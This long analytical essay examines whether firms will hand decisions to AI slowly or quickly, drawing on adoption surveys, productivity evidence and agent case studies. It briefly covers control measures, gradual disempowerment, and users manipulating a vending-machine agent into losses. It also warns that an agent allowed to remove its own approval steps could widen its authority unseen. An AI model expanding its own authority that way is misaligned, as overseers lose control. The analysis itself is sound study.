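*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if the view allows for gradual progress, over a few decades, to systems that can substitute for people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They would ideally have called the essay "AI as Technology", but they wanted a title that would distinguish them from people who regard AI as an exception to history. Readers reassured by the word "normal" may therefore expect a smaller change than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

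### Control as the work that remains

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, which includes specifying what it should do. They argue that specification is already a surprisingly large part of the effort when a firm outsources software, and they expect people to work at the boundaries between AI systems that do different tasks. Firms will be tempted to remove those people and let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the resulting errors and risks will discourage this, and that regulation will add to the market pressure against it.

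Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect people to approve every decision an AI system makes. They write that in most settings this wastes much of the benefit of automation, so approval either turns into rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe alternative. They prefer methods that need less human attention. Auditors can test a system before use and at intervals afterwards, and monitoring tools can alert a person when it behaves unexpectedly. Circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a set threshold. Firms can also restrict it to the data and tools it needs, and make its actions reversible.

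In the claims department, this is roughly the exceptions stage, where people still control the rules. So Narayanan and Kapoor already expect firms to hand over most individual decisions, but they forecast that firms will stop short of the rule-setting stage. In the joint statement, they and the *AI 2027* team agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including technology companies.

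Writers on gradual disempowerment, such as Kulveit and colleagues, object that people could lose control of events even if the handover is slow, because competition favours firms that give up oversight. This could happen through a long series of small decisions that each make sense to the manager making them, without any sudden leap in capability.

Much of the support for this objection comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of approvals. If checking every claim is expensive enough to lose an insurer its customers, then checking one claim in twenty also costs something, and a rival that checks one in a hundred has an advantage. The same pressure applies to each of their preferred controls, though it weakens as the controls get cheaper. Their main reply is that badly controlled AI is bad for business. That should limit errors that the firm pays for, such as fraudulent payouts, but it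 does not protect human direction. If an AI set an insurer's rules profitably and with few errors, competition would not penalize the insurer for having no one who understood why the rules worked.

A slow handover gives people more time to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor stress that people can intervene at many points in the long chain from capability to effect. It is less certain that anyone will use that time. In a May 2026 essay, they attribute America's poor record on preparing for AI's risks partly to veto points and excessive procedure that have built up in government over decades. Slow institutions delay the spread of AI, but they also delay the rules that would keep it under human control. Gradual change may also be harder to resist, because there is no obvious moment to raise the alarm and a firm that has reorganized around AI decisions loses money if it goes back. Even if the handover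 takes decades, people could end up with little say in what firms do.

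## What firms have done with AI so far

Premise 3 of the slow argument is that AI needs complementary changes, as the electric motor did. If that is true, firms that only add AI to their existing processes should gain little. Surveys and usage records from 2025 and 2026 allow a partial check. A firm can give its staff access to AI, get them to use it regularly, redesign workflows around it, produce more because of it, and let it make decisions. Most of the evidence is about the first two steps, but the argument is mainly about the later ones.

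### How many firms use AI

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They reasoned that a chief executive or finance director has an informed view of one firm, even though nobody can predict AI's effects across the whole economy. On average, 69 per cent of firms used AI. The share ranged from 59 per cent in Australia to 78 per cent in the United States, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study.

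The researchers revised the study in October 2026. 24 Chasa (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper, reports that the new version covers nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries and that 78 per cent of their firms use AI. Some of the rise from 69 per cent may come from the added countries. The British figures show growth more clearly because the added countries don't affect them. Klement, in *High hopes*, an investment newsletter, reports that use in Britain rose from 61 per cent in early 2025 to 71 per cent by January 2026.

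The Census Bureau's figure is far lower. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Much of that figure comes from a change of wording. The Bureau had been asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and late in 2025 it began asking about use in any business function. TechInformed reports that the old series stood at about 10 per cent and the new one at 18, so the new wording alone nearly doubled the rate. Adoption was also growing before the change. The rate on the old question rose by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025.

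The management consultancy McKinsey is at the other extreme, with a 2026 figure of 89 per cent, reported by Asianet Newsable. Surveys of workers fall in between. The St. Louis Fed, one of America's regional central banks, tracks workers' use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), and the polling company Gallup surveys American employees. *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*, in Hürriyet Daily News, describes the European Central Bank's survey of eurozone consumers.

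| Survey | Who or what counts as using AI | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, end of 2025 | Firms using AI in any business function | 18% | Allen |
| Executives in four countries, winter 2025–26 | Firms now using some AI technology | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| McKinsey, 2026 | Organizations using AI in at least one function | 89% | Asianet Newsable |
| St. Louis Fed, early 2026 | American workers using AI on the job | 43% | TechInformed |
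| Gallup, May 2026 | American employees using AI at work | 52% | 24 Chasa |
| European Central Bank, August 2026 | Eurozone workers using AI at work at least weekly | 44% | Hürriyet Daily News |

### Why the figures differ so much

The wording of a survey question can more than double the share of firms that report using AI. In research that Castellacci cites, 7 per cent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services, and 17 per cent used it in any business function. Surveys also define AI differently. According to TechRadar's *Is AI at work actually helping?*, the executives' survey covered robots (9 per cent of firms) and autonomous vehicles (3 per cent) as well as text generation (41 per cent), but the St. Louis Fed asks only about generative AI.

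Survey results also depend on whether the survey counts firms or the people who work in them, because large firms are more likely to use AI. For example, an economy might have 90 firms of five people and 10 firms of 500. If a tenth of the small firms and nine tenths of the large ones use AI, then 18 per cent of firms use it, but those firms employ 83 per cent of the workforce. A survey that reaches mostly large firms, or gives them more weight, will therefore produce a much higher figure for the same economy.

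Estimates of AI adoption also depend on whether workers or firms are surveyed. An employee may use a chatbot that the employer never bought, and an executive may report a subscription that few of the staff use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* that worker surveys show higher adoption in the United States than in Europe, while firm surveys show the reverse. Both could be right if European firms buy AI more often and American staff use it more, but differences between the questionnaires seem at least as likely to explain the discrepancy.

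Castellacci thinks the problem is studying AI use firm by firm, since a single firm may have many AI applications that it bought or built for different purposes. Of the 44 recent studies he reviewed, only four recorded what firms used AI for. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, also argues that datasets on AI measure different things and can lead to different conclusions.

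All the figures in the table measure only adoption. Using AI to draft an email counts the same as using it to pay a claim, so neither 18 per cent nor 89 per cent is evidence about how soon firms will hand over to AI.

### AI against electricity and the telephone

People who expect a fast handover often point out that AI is spreading more quickly than earlier technologies. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compares the rates of adoption. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70 per cent of American households, and the telephone took about six. On a line fitted to successful inventions, the time to reach 70 per cent fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000.

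Epoch AI then extended the trend to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. On that trend, a typical technology released that year would take about 8 years to reach 10 per cent of its potential users and 10.5 years to reach 30 per cent. Just under two years after ChatGPT's release, 10 per cent of Americans were using it weekly, and about six months later 30 per cent were.

Epoch AI acknowledges that it is comparing individuals with households, and that its earlier technologies are mostly consumer electronics. Counting from GPT-3, the 2020 forerunner of ChatGPT, would add two years, though the spread would still be faster than the trend. Narayanan and Kapoor make the more serious objection that reaching users is not the same as changing how they work. A household had to be wired to adopt electricity, whereas the comparison counts someone who opens a free website once a week. About 95 per cent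 of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 paid nothing. Epoch AI also lists the need for organizational restructuring among the reasons the pace might not last.

A comparison based on work would be more useful for the argument that AI will spread slowly. TechInformed reports that Americans were using AI in 5.2 per cent of their work hours in early 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT's release. Electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power for factory machinery in 1899, about sixteen years after manufacturers first used them. The two percentages are only loosely comparable, because consulting a chatbot during an hour of work is a much weaker form of use than running a machine entirely on electricity. The comparison still suggests that AI has spread faster in the early phase, but it does not cover the later phase, when manufacturers had to rebuild their factories and most of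 the motor's delay occurred.

Epoch AI found that paying customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models move nearly all of their usage to the newest model within two months, because it works with the connection they already have. Factories, by contrast, had to install new motors at each stage of electrification. A firm that has built a good connection to AI can therefore adopt later improvements with little extra work, even if the first connection took years.

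### How much people use it

Firms use AI much less than the adoption figures suggest. More than two thirds of the executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI themselves in a typical week, but the average was only 1.5 hours. According to Klement, 7 per cent used it for more than five hours. In a May 2026 survey of businesses in part of the American Midwest and South, 34 per cent said a small share of their employees used AI regularly and 25 per cent were still testing it, according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*.

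*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern by asking a representative sample of Americans how they use AI in their jobs. The New Republic reports that in three quarters of occupations at least a fifth of workers used it, but mostly for a few tasks. Even for the tasks where use was highest, such as reading documents for technical information or analysing data for trends, only about 60 per cent of workers used it. People with the same job often differed in whether they used AI at all.

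These differences count somewhat against Patel's explanation that uptake was slow because the models were not good enough. Two people doing the same job have access to much the same models, so something else must explain why only one of them uses AI, perhaps habit, the employer's rules or a lack of trust. But Patel might reply that both would use a really capable model, and use is rising quickly where AI already does well. In professional, scientific and technical services, the share of workers using generative AI for work rose from 52 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 70 per cent a year later, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026).

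Usage records don't depend on people's memory. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to large organizations. Three of the five authors work for OpenAI, and the other two, from Columbia and Wharton, were its paid contractors. OpenAI has an interest in showing that firms' use of its product is growing, but the study could only be done with access to its records.

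They measured use in output tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates. Between June 2025 and March 2026 the total grew about sevenfold. Use by firms that already had the product in June 2025 grew nearly fourfold, which accounts for about half of the total growth, and new customers account for the rest. The growth among existing customers matters for the slow argument because it shows use deepening within firms. However, tokens are a poor measure of useful work, because a model that gives longer answers produces more tokens for the same question.

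American public companies that bought the product were larger and spent more on research and overheads than those that did not. Chatterji and colleagues take this as a sign that early adopters had already invested more in intangibles, as we would expect from Premise 3. A simpler explanation is that big companies with big budgets buy more of everything. Within firms, early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones, and marketing staff sent more than executives. People mostly asked for help with writing, communication and summarizing information, and they did so across many tasks instead of one workflow. This looks more like individual employees using a tool than firms changing their procedures. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that AI's long-run value depends on whether this scattered use becomes something the organization as a whole can do.

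The study ends in March 2026, when nearly all the output came from chat. By the end of September, agents generated more than half of the output tokens of OpenAI's business customers in the European Union, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe* (2026), which summarizes a report by OpenAI. Weekly use of agents by small and medium-sized businesses there rose more than eightfold between early May and early October. The share of tokens exaggerates how much work agents do, since an agent generates a lot of text to finish a single task, and an eightfold rise is easy from a small base. Even so, the figures support the view that firms will adopt AI quickly. Firms seem to have moved from asking questions to assigning tasks within months, without waiting for a new generation of managers or buildings.

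### Redesigning the work

The main source on whether firms are changing their workflows is McKinsey's survey, which found that 46 per cent of organizations had moved beyond the pilot stage, so roughly half of those using AI were still trying it out. Outside a small group of high performers, only about a quarter had redesigned workflows around AI, Asianet Newsable reports. McKinsey concluded that firms have the tools but have not reorganized around them.

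McKinsey's survey suggests that high performers do well because they redesigned their work. McKinsey sells advice on reorganization, which is a reason to be careful with that suggestion. Successful firms also have more money and better managers to carry out a redesign, so the redesign may not be what made them successful. The evidence on computers in the 1990s had the same problem.

The quarter gives only weak support to either side, because respondents may have meant different things by redesigning a workflow. An insurer that has changed only how it handles pet claims could truthfully say it has redesigned one. Defenders of the slow argument can cite the quarter as proof that few firms have done the hard part. Yet if a quarter of ordinary organizations really had rebuilt their work around AI in the less than four years that ChatGPT had been available, they would be far ahead of the factory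 owners of the 1890s.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of respondents from organizations with more than a billion dollars in revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent the year before. Among smaller organizations the share was flat at 22 per cent. This is evidence against the view that small, nimble firms will move first, although a survey of existing organizations will miss many start-ups. In 32 per cent of organizations, managers had decided against buying some software because they could build it in-house with AI coding tools. This changed how those firms work without requiring them to reorganize first.

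Obstacles to redesign come from both inside and outside firms. Peck (2026), in the Axios article *AI's anti-change agents*, reports that one executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what it had bought. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public, it listed resistance to change within organizations as an obstacle to its growth. Companies have to disclose risks in such filings, but an AI company has little reason to invent this one. Banks are holding back because they fear having to pay when an agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer does not want. That obstacle lies outside the firm, so it belongs under Premise 4.

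### Why gains shrink between the task and the firm

Among eurozone workers who use AI, 56 per cent said they completed more work and 47 per cent said the quality was better. In the American study, researchers asked users how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and estimated from their answers a productivity gain of about 5 per cent, according to The New Republic.

Executives report much smaller effects. In *Firm Data on AI*, 89 per cent reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years and more than 90 per cent reported none on employment. The average productivity gain was about 0.3 per cent, according to Klement. If all of it came from the 11 per cent of firms that noticed an effect, those firms gained between 2 and 3 per cent on average. According to 24 Chasa, the October revision puts the gain at 0.2 per cent a year, or about 0.6 per cent over three years,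 again with almost no effect on employment. Even the higher figure would be hard to see in national statistics.

Several things could explain the gap between workers and executives, and only some of them support Premise 3. First, people use AI too little for it to matter much yet. If AI makes the 5.2 per cent of work hours in which Americans use it 50 per cent more productive, output rises by 2.6 per cent. Similarly, if the 5 per cent gain applies only to users, and about 43 per cent of workers use AI, the gain across the workforce is about 2 per cent. Light use would keep the effect small even if firms had no need to reorganize.

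Executives may also miss an effect of this size. The survey defined productivity as sales per employee, which changes with prices and demand, so a finance director could hardly detect a 1 per cent contribution from AI amid three years of other changes. If competing firms all cut costs and pass the savings on as lower prices, sales per employee may not rise at all. Intangible investment could also hide part of the gain.

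The remaining possibility is that AI does make workers more productive, but the gains don't reach the firm's results. NDTV's *AI Making Workers More Productive, Not Companies, Claims McKinsey Top Executive* reports that Eric Kutcher, who chairs McKinsey in North America, said in October 2026 that people were getting more productive individually but "just changing some of the work that they are doing". In McKinsey's August data, eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent said it had contributed to their company's operating profits, the same share as a year earlier. Some of the time saved also goes into checking. Eurozone users who did not produce more most often blamed the time it took to check and correct what AI had written.

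Programming is the best place to test this explanation, because AI is good at it and programmers use AI heavily. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. Patel's explanation does not fit this well, since the models were evidently good enough to multiply the amount of code. Before a release, people still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it. Brian Elliott, an adviser at the consulting firm Charter, told Axios that AI has sped up writing code but not figuring out what to do with it.

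This is the strongest support for Premise 3 among the findings of 2025 and 2026, but it is only partial. Slow code review may be an ordinary bottleneck, and a 30 per cent rise in releases is a large gain for firms that had mostly changed nothing else. The missing downloads suggest a different limit, since customers may have no time for more software, and reorganizing the software firm would not change that.

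Investors expect more of AI in this field. *The AI productivity boom has begun* (Mukherjee) describes a study by Blumenfeld, Hazell and two other economists of companies that employ programmers but do not sell software, such as eBay and Airbnb. They compared how closely each company's shares tracked an index of AI stocks with how much the company spent on programmers' pay. They found that between November 2022 and December 2025, AI raised the market's valuation of software engineering by the same amount as a permanent 32.6 per cent increase in productivity would have. That is a forecast by shareholders, and any bubble in AI shares would inflate it. If the forecast is right, most of the large gains at these companies are still to come.

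Other evidence from companies is discouraging. NDTV's *Just 13% Of Companies Getting Real Return On Investment From AI* reports on a survey of 2,002 technology chiefs by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, between May and July 2026. Only 13 per cent said AI had added significant value, and 51 per cent expected it to raise their overall technology costs. These executives are responsible for introducing AI, so one would expect them to judge it generously. Peck also cites Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who found that revenue per worker and profit margins were flat at the large American companies in the S&P 500 outside the seven biggest technology firms.

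Some European evidence points the other way. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the European association of chambers of commerce, found that AI adoption went with higher labour productivity across Europe. The link was strongest for image recognition and process automation. The fixed-effects regression removes differences between the groups compared that stay constant over time, but something else, such as a wave of new investment, could have raised both AI use and productivity. Process automation changes a workflow more than a writing assistant does, so the result, if it holds up, would fit Premise 3 better than the idea that AI raises productivity wherever staff have access to it.

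Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), staff at the Federal Reserve Board, judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has had a small effect on economy-wide productivity so far. They think the recent pickup in American productivity growth probably reflects factors that predate generative AI, but they expect AI's effects to become large and persistent.

### What executives expect next

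The executives in *Firm Data on AI* expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, raise output by 0.8 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. That would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028, not counting any that new firms create. American executives expected a larger productivity gain of 2.25 per cent. Individual expectations varied widely, and TechRadar reports that 60 per cent expected no effect on productivity, 25 per cent a small gain and 12 per cent a large one.

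These forecasts support the view that the handover will be slow. A gain of 1.4 per cent over three years is less than half a percentage point a year, while American manufacturers' TFP grew by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s. If most managers expect little change, they are unlikely to be planning the reorganization needed for larger gains.

But these executives used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and they replied before agents became common in business during 2026. There is also some sign that they underestimate adoption. About three quarters of them expected their firms to use AI at some point in the following three years, and within a year the revised survey found 78 per cent doing so, though in a different set of countries. American employees, whom the researchers also asked, disagreed about the direction of the effect on employment, expecting AI to raise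 it at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

### Who makes the decisions

None of these surveys measures what share of a firm's decisions AI makes, so the evidence on the handover is indirect. Much of it suggests that firms and professionals have kept the decisions that matter most to them. The New Republic reports that health workers have used AI less for diagnosis and treatment plans than many experts predicted, perhaps because they do not trust it with sensitive information or do not trust its work. Some eurozone workers whose output had not increased said they were worried about keeping control. Banks that stop a project for fear of liability are also refusing to let an agent spend a customer's money.

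In a survey of nearly 500 European executives, lawyers and personnel managers by the law firm Littler, 28 per cent reported job cuts linked to AI, up from 13 per cent in 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News. These cuts do not necessarily show that firms have handed work over to AI, because the question covered both actual and anticipated use. A firm that dismisses claims handlers because it expects software to replace them has not yet handed over their decisions, and may have to rehire some of them.

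The growing use of agents is the best evidence that a handover may have begun, because a firm that assigns a whole task to an agent also leaves it many of the small choices along the way. How much this matters depends on whether anyone checks the result. A programmer may approve an agent's code without reading it, like a claims handler who only clicks "pay", and token counts would not show whether the code had been read.

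Castellacci's proposal to study applications instead of firms would help here. He uses a list of 3,611 AI applications that the US federal government reports using. A similar list for insurers could record, for each application, whether a person approves every result, how often that person overrules the AI, and who can change the rules. Allianz already publishes something close to the first of these items for its German pet insurance.

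## Whether AI agents could reorganize firms faster

Premise 4 of the slow argument is that better AI does not by itself speed up the other changes a firm must make. Narayanan and Kapoor defend it by citing limits outside the AI system, such as regulators. But much of the delay in past transitions arose inside firms, where people had to study the old process, design a new one, replace the equipment and learn to use it. Electric motors could not do this work for factory owners, but AI agents can do some of it. An incumbent, meaning an existing firm with established processes, staff and customers, may therefore need less time than the history of electric motors suggests. How much time an agent saves depends on what the firm lets it do.

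### Four powers

An insurer could let an AI agent do any of four things in its claims department. The agent could work inside the old workflow, for example by reading garages' repair estimates. It could propose a new workflow after searching the department's records to find where claims are delayed. It could build the new workflow by writing the software, moving the data and setting up access rights. Or it could decide to adopt the new workflow without waiting for a manager, then run it and keep changing it.

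AI agents remove much of the human-paced work of reorganizing a firm only when they build the new process or make the decisions. An agent that just reads estimates leaves the existing process unchanged. An agent that proposes a new process may take an afternoon, where consultants would need three months of interviews, but the proposal still has to wait for the managers' attention, the technology department's budget and the next training day.

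Building and deciding also make different demands on an agent. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such systems, distinguishes work that ends when the agent delivers a result from a responsibility that continues while other people respond and circumstances change. Writing a program can end at delivery, but an agent running a claims department always has to keep track of what is unfinished and notice when something it settled last month needs another look.

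### Building: the port of Bun

The port of Bun is a well-documented case of agents rebuilding a large piece of software. Bun runs and packages programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused crashes and leaks. Rust, another language, catches many of these mistakes before a program can run. In May 2026 Sumner had agents based on Anthropic's Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, and he adopted the result after 11 days.

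*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the steps of the rewrite. Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each common pattern, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then ran about 50 automated loops, in which one agent wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and the corrections were made before the next round. The reviewing agents received only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning. Two minutes into the full run, agents began interfering with each other's work, so Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once and produced about 1,300 lines a minute.

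The agents wrote the code in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but it didn't compile, and they spent another 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. Most of the remaining time went on getting the program to pass its existing tests on every operating system. The computing would have cost around 165,000 dollars at list prices. Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. By that estimate, the agents were roughly thirty times faster. The port broke 19 things that had worked before, all since repaired, and the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one. In July the programmer Simon Willison found the Rust version in the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on his computer, and concluded that it was running on millions of devices (Willison 2026).

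Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an Anthropic model before its release. His figure of a year of engineers' work is a guess. But the code, tests and errors are documented, and the work was remarkably fast even if his guess is three times too high.

The port is a poorer guide to reorganizing a firm, because the old program defined exactly what the new one had to do. Sumner deliberately kept the same design, and the agents could use a test suite with more than a million checks to tell when they had reproduced it. This was like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor but keeping the shafts. An insurer replacing its claims software could also use the old system as a model, though few such systems are likely to have tests as thorough. But an insurer that wants its claims department to work differently would have no comparable way to check whether the new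 arrangement was right.

Few people outside AI companies work with agents as Sumner did. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied records from Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. In one week in June, 67.4 per cent of business users never ran two agents at the same time. Among OpenAI's own staff the share was 10.7 per cent, and 28.6 per cent ran five or more at once at some point that week.

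People also gave Codex larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues used software to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours of work rose from 2.1 per cent in December 2025 to 25.6 per cent by May 2026. The increase suggests that users found such requests worthwhile, but the figures come from a small sample of people who let OpenAI train on their data, and they do not measure whether Codex completed the work.

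### Running: a vending machine

Experiments in which agents run even a tiny business have gone less well. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) recounts how Anthropic put Claude in charge of a small vending machine in its office, and the machine had lost money by the end of the month. Anthropic repeated the experiment months later with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved substantially. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, however, users could easily manipulate the same system, which lost over 1,000 dollars, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Journalists writing about an AI shopkeeper presumably try harder to trick it than Anthropic's own staff do, and some of an insurer's customers will try harder than the journalists.

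Models have improved since those experiments, but agents still make basic mistakes when running a business. *AutoVend* (2026) has agents manage a simulated vending business for months. In one run, an agent using the model Kimi K3 saw that the warehouse held 4,701 items in total and tried to restock seven sites. The simulation rejected all 49 deliveries because the warehouse did not have enough of the particular products. In another run, the agent placed an identical order for 21 products six times in about five weeks, even though some of them had not sold at all. It bought 80 more units of one unsold product when the warehouse already had 2,158. The paper presents these cases as illustrations and makes no claim about how common they are. The second case matters for reorganization because the agent did not notice that its own routine was failing and change it, which is what an agent redesigning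 a firm most needs to do.

### The circle over authority

Even if agents become good enough to run a department, the forecast that they would then reorganize firms quickly is circular. Agents would speed up the handover by reorganizing the firm, but they can do the whole job only if the firm has already handed over the decision to reorganize, which belongs to the rule-setting stage. So a firm's reason for giving agents full authority has to be something other than the speed they would have with it, such as trust built on smaller tasks, pressure from competitors or carelessness.

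The circle does not rule out a fast handover, because a firm can grant authority in small steps. An insurer might let an agent change the order in which staff see files. If that goes well for a quarter, the insurer could let it choose which claims below 500 dollars need a second reader, and keep the old rules ready in case of trouble. Sumner similarly let the agents write and save code, took away the commands they had misused, and kept the large decisions for himself, such as whether to translate everything at once and when to adopt the result. Each step gives the firm evidence for deciding on the next, but the firm still has to wait for that evidence, no matter how fast the agent works.

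Permission to remove approval steps differs from other small grants of authority because an agent can use it to remove the steps that constrain it. Its authority can then grow without anyone granting more. An insurer that wanted to hand over authority in stages would have to prevent the agent from changing those steps. It would also need a manager who reads the agent's proposals. If she approves each one unread because the last fifty were good, the agent is in effect making the decisions.

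### The five causes of the motor's delay

Manufacturers took decades to benefit from electric motors because power was expensive, their old plant still worked, better layouts took time to devise, they lacked suitable machines and skills, and the labour market changed only with the war. AI agents would affect some of these causes much more than others.

The price of computing is the nearest equivalent to expensive power. Firms buy AI over the internet without building a power station, so this obstacle had mostly gone before agents arrived, but it could return. Citadel Securities (2026), the trading firm of the financier Ken Griffin, argues that replacing office work would take orders of magnitude more computing than firms use now. Rising demand would push up the price, and firms would stop replacing people wherever an agent cost more than an employee. In the Bun port, the price of computing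 would have had to rise more than three and a half times before people were cheaper, assuming that an engineer costs 200,000 dollars a year and Sumner's three would therefore have cost 600,000. The price might not have to rise as much for work that people already do quickly and cheaply.

Agents make the biggest difference in replacing what a firm has already built, at least where that is software. Like the factory owners who kept their old shafts, Sumner had an existing system that was hard to replace. He says that without the port, he would realistically have left Bun as it was and kept fixing the same kinds of bugs forever, since no one could justify a year without improvements for users. He adds that until very recently, a project like his could not change its programming language. Johnston and colleagues argue that electrification often required firms to rebuild plants, while agents let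 them try new workflows at relatively low cost, so new methods may spread faster this time. But not everything an established firm has built up is software. A life insurer, for example, has to honour policies it sold thirty years ago, as they were worded then.

Firms have to search for better layouts, and there is good experimental evidence that knowing what other firms have done can shorten the search. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a trial with 515 fast-growing start-ups. All of them received access to leading AI models, credit to pay for it and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied how AI-native companies, those organized around AI from the start, arrange their production and teams, while the rest attended general workshops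 on entrepreneurship. One company in the trial rebuilt the whole chain of work done by its dispatcher, scheduler, bookkeeper and debt collectors as a series of AI modules.

The firms that studied the cases found 44 per cent more uses for AI, completed 12 per cent more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They needed no more staff and sought 39.5 per cent less outside investment. Because both groups had the same tools and training, the difference must come from knowing where to use the tools. That supports the view that firms have trouble finding new designs, but it also suggests that they can overcome some of that trouble within ten weeks, the length of the programme. The revenue gains were largest among the most successful tenth of firms, so a typical start-up gained less than the average suggests. Start-ups also have fewer old processes to undo than incumbents do, and people rather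 than agents did the searching. An agent that had read hundreds of such cases might advise an incumbent just as well, but the trial did not test that.

Agents could also test designs before a firm commits to one. *AI-Decision Checkpoints for AI-Augmented Business Process Management* (2026) describes a method that starts with a working computer model of the current process and simulates alternatives under the same assumptions. Some alternatives use agents to read emails or screen for fraud, while others make only conventional changes, such as doing two steps at the same time. Including the conventional versions helps avoid crediting AI with gains that better organization would have produced anyway. An agent could run thousands of these simulations overnight and find where files would pile up. The simulations can't establish whether customers would accept the new process, because they include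 only the reactions that someone has put into them.

With AI agents, firms could copy skills instead of retraining workers. Once a firm has set up an agent that handles disputed repair costs well, it can install the same agent in every office, whereas each new employee has to learn the job. Users of OpenAI's Codex can save instructions for a recurring task as a "skill" and share it with colleagues. The proportion of weekly users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4 per cent at the beginning of March 2026 to 26.6 per cent in mid-June.

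People still have to learn to work with agents, but they can learn quickly if their firm pushes them. In January 2026 OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters did almost none of their AI work through Codex. By early April it produced about 20 per cent of their AI output, and within another month about 75 per cent. The company was running training sessions at the time. In other firms, Codex produced only 1.9 per cent of the average legal user's output. All these firms could use the same technology, so Johnston and colleagues attribute differences like this to factors such as access to files, managers' expectations, and whether someone can review the agent's work. Cost probably matters too, because OpenAI's staff can use as much AI as they like.

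Managers may be slower to learn than their staff. An executive recruiter told Peck that some companies are replacing 20 to 30 per cent of their leadership because those executives cannot make the change to AI. Replacing executives is expensive, and the claim comes from someone who earns fees by finding the replacements.

Copying works only for knowledge that the agent already has. Patel, who dismisses slow diffusion as an excuse for weak models, also thinks people underrate how much most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. He describes a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel argued that nobody would pay to train a separate model for each laboratory's way of preparing slides, whereas a person learns it on the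 job. In December 2025, he saw no reliable way for AI to do the same. Written skills partly solve this problem, but someone who has the knowledge must write it down.

Cheap AI agents give firms a reason to save labour even without the rising wages that manufacturers installing electric motors faced in the 1920s. But those manufacturers kept their workers longer, which made training them more worthwhile. An insurer that expects agents to replace its claims handlers has little reason to train them, and handlers who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to explain how they recognize a dishonest garage. Announcing job cuts before reorganizing may therefore slow the reorganization.

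### Trials, other firms and liability

Some delays come from waiting for events in the world, which agents cannot speed up. Suppose an insurer worries that a new process will raise the share of claims it wrongly refuses from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. A trial to detect that rise needs about 7,750 claims under each process by the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise). A department that receives 50 claims a day would take 310 days to collect both sets. One that receives 500 a day would take about a month, so large incumbents have an advantage. Running old claims through the new process would be quicker and would show how often it gets them wrong, but not whether customers leave or fraudsters discover what gets through.

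In a firm's dealings with suppliers and customers, agents may help most by making agreement unnecessary. For example, if an agent can read photographed estimates, an insurer and its garages don't have to wait for a standard format. Agreements about money are harder to avoid. Procter & Gamble and its retailers had to decide for themselves to give up their promotional discounts.

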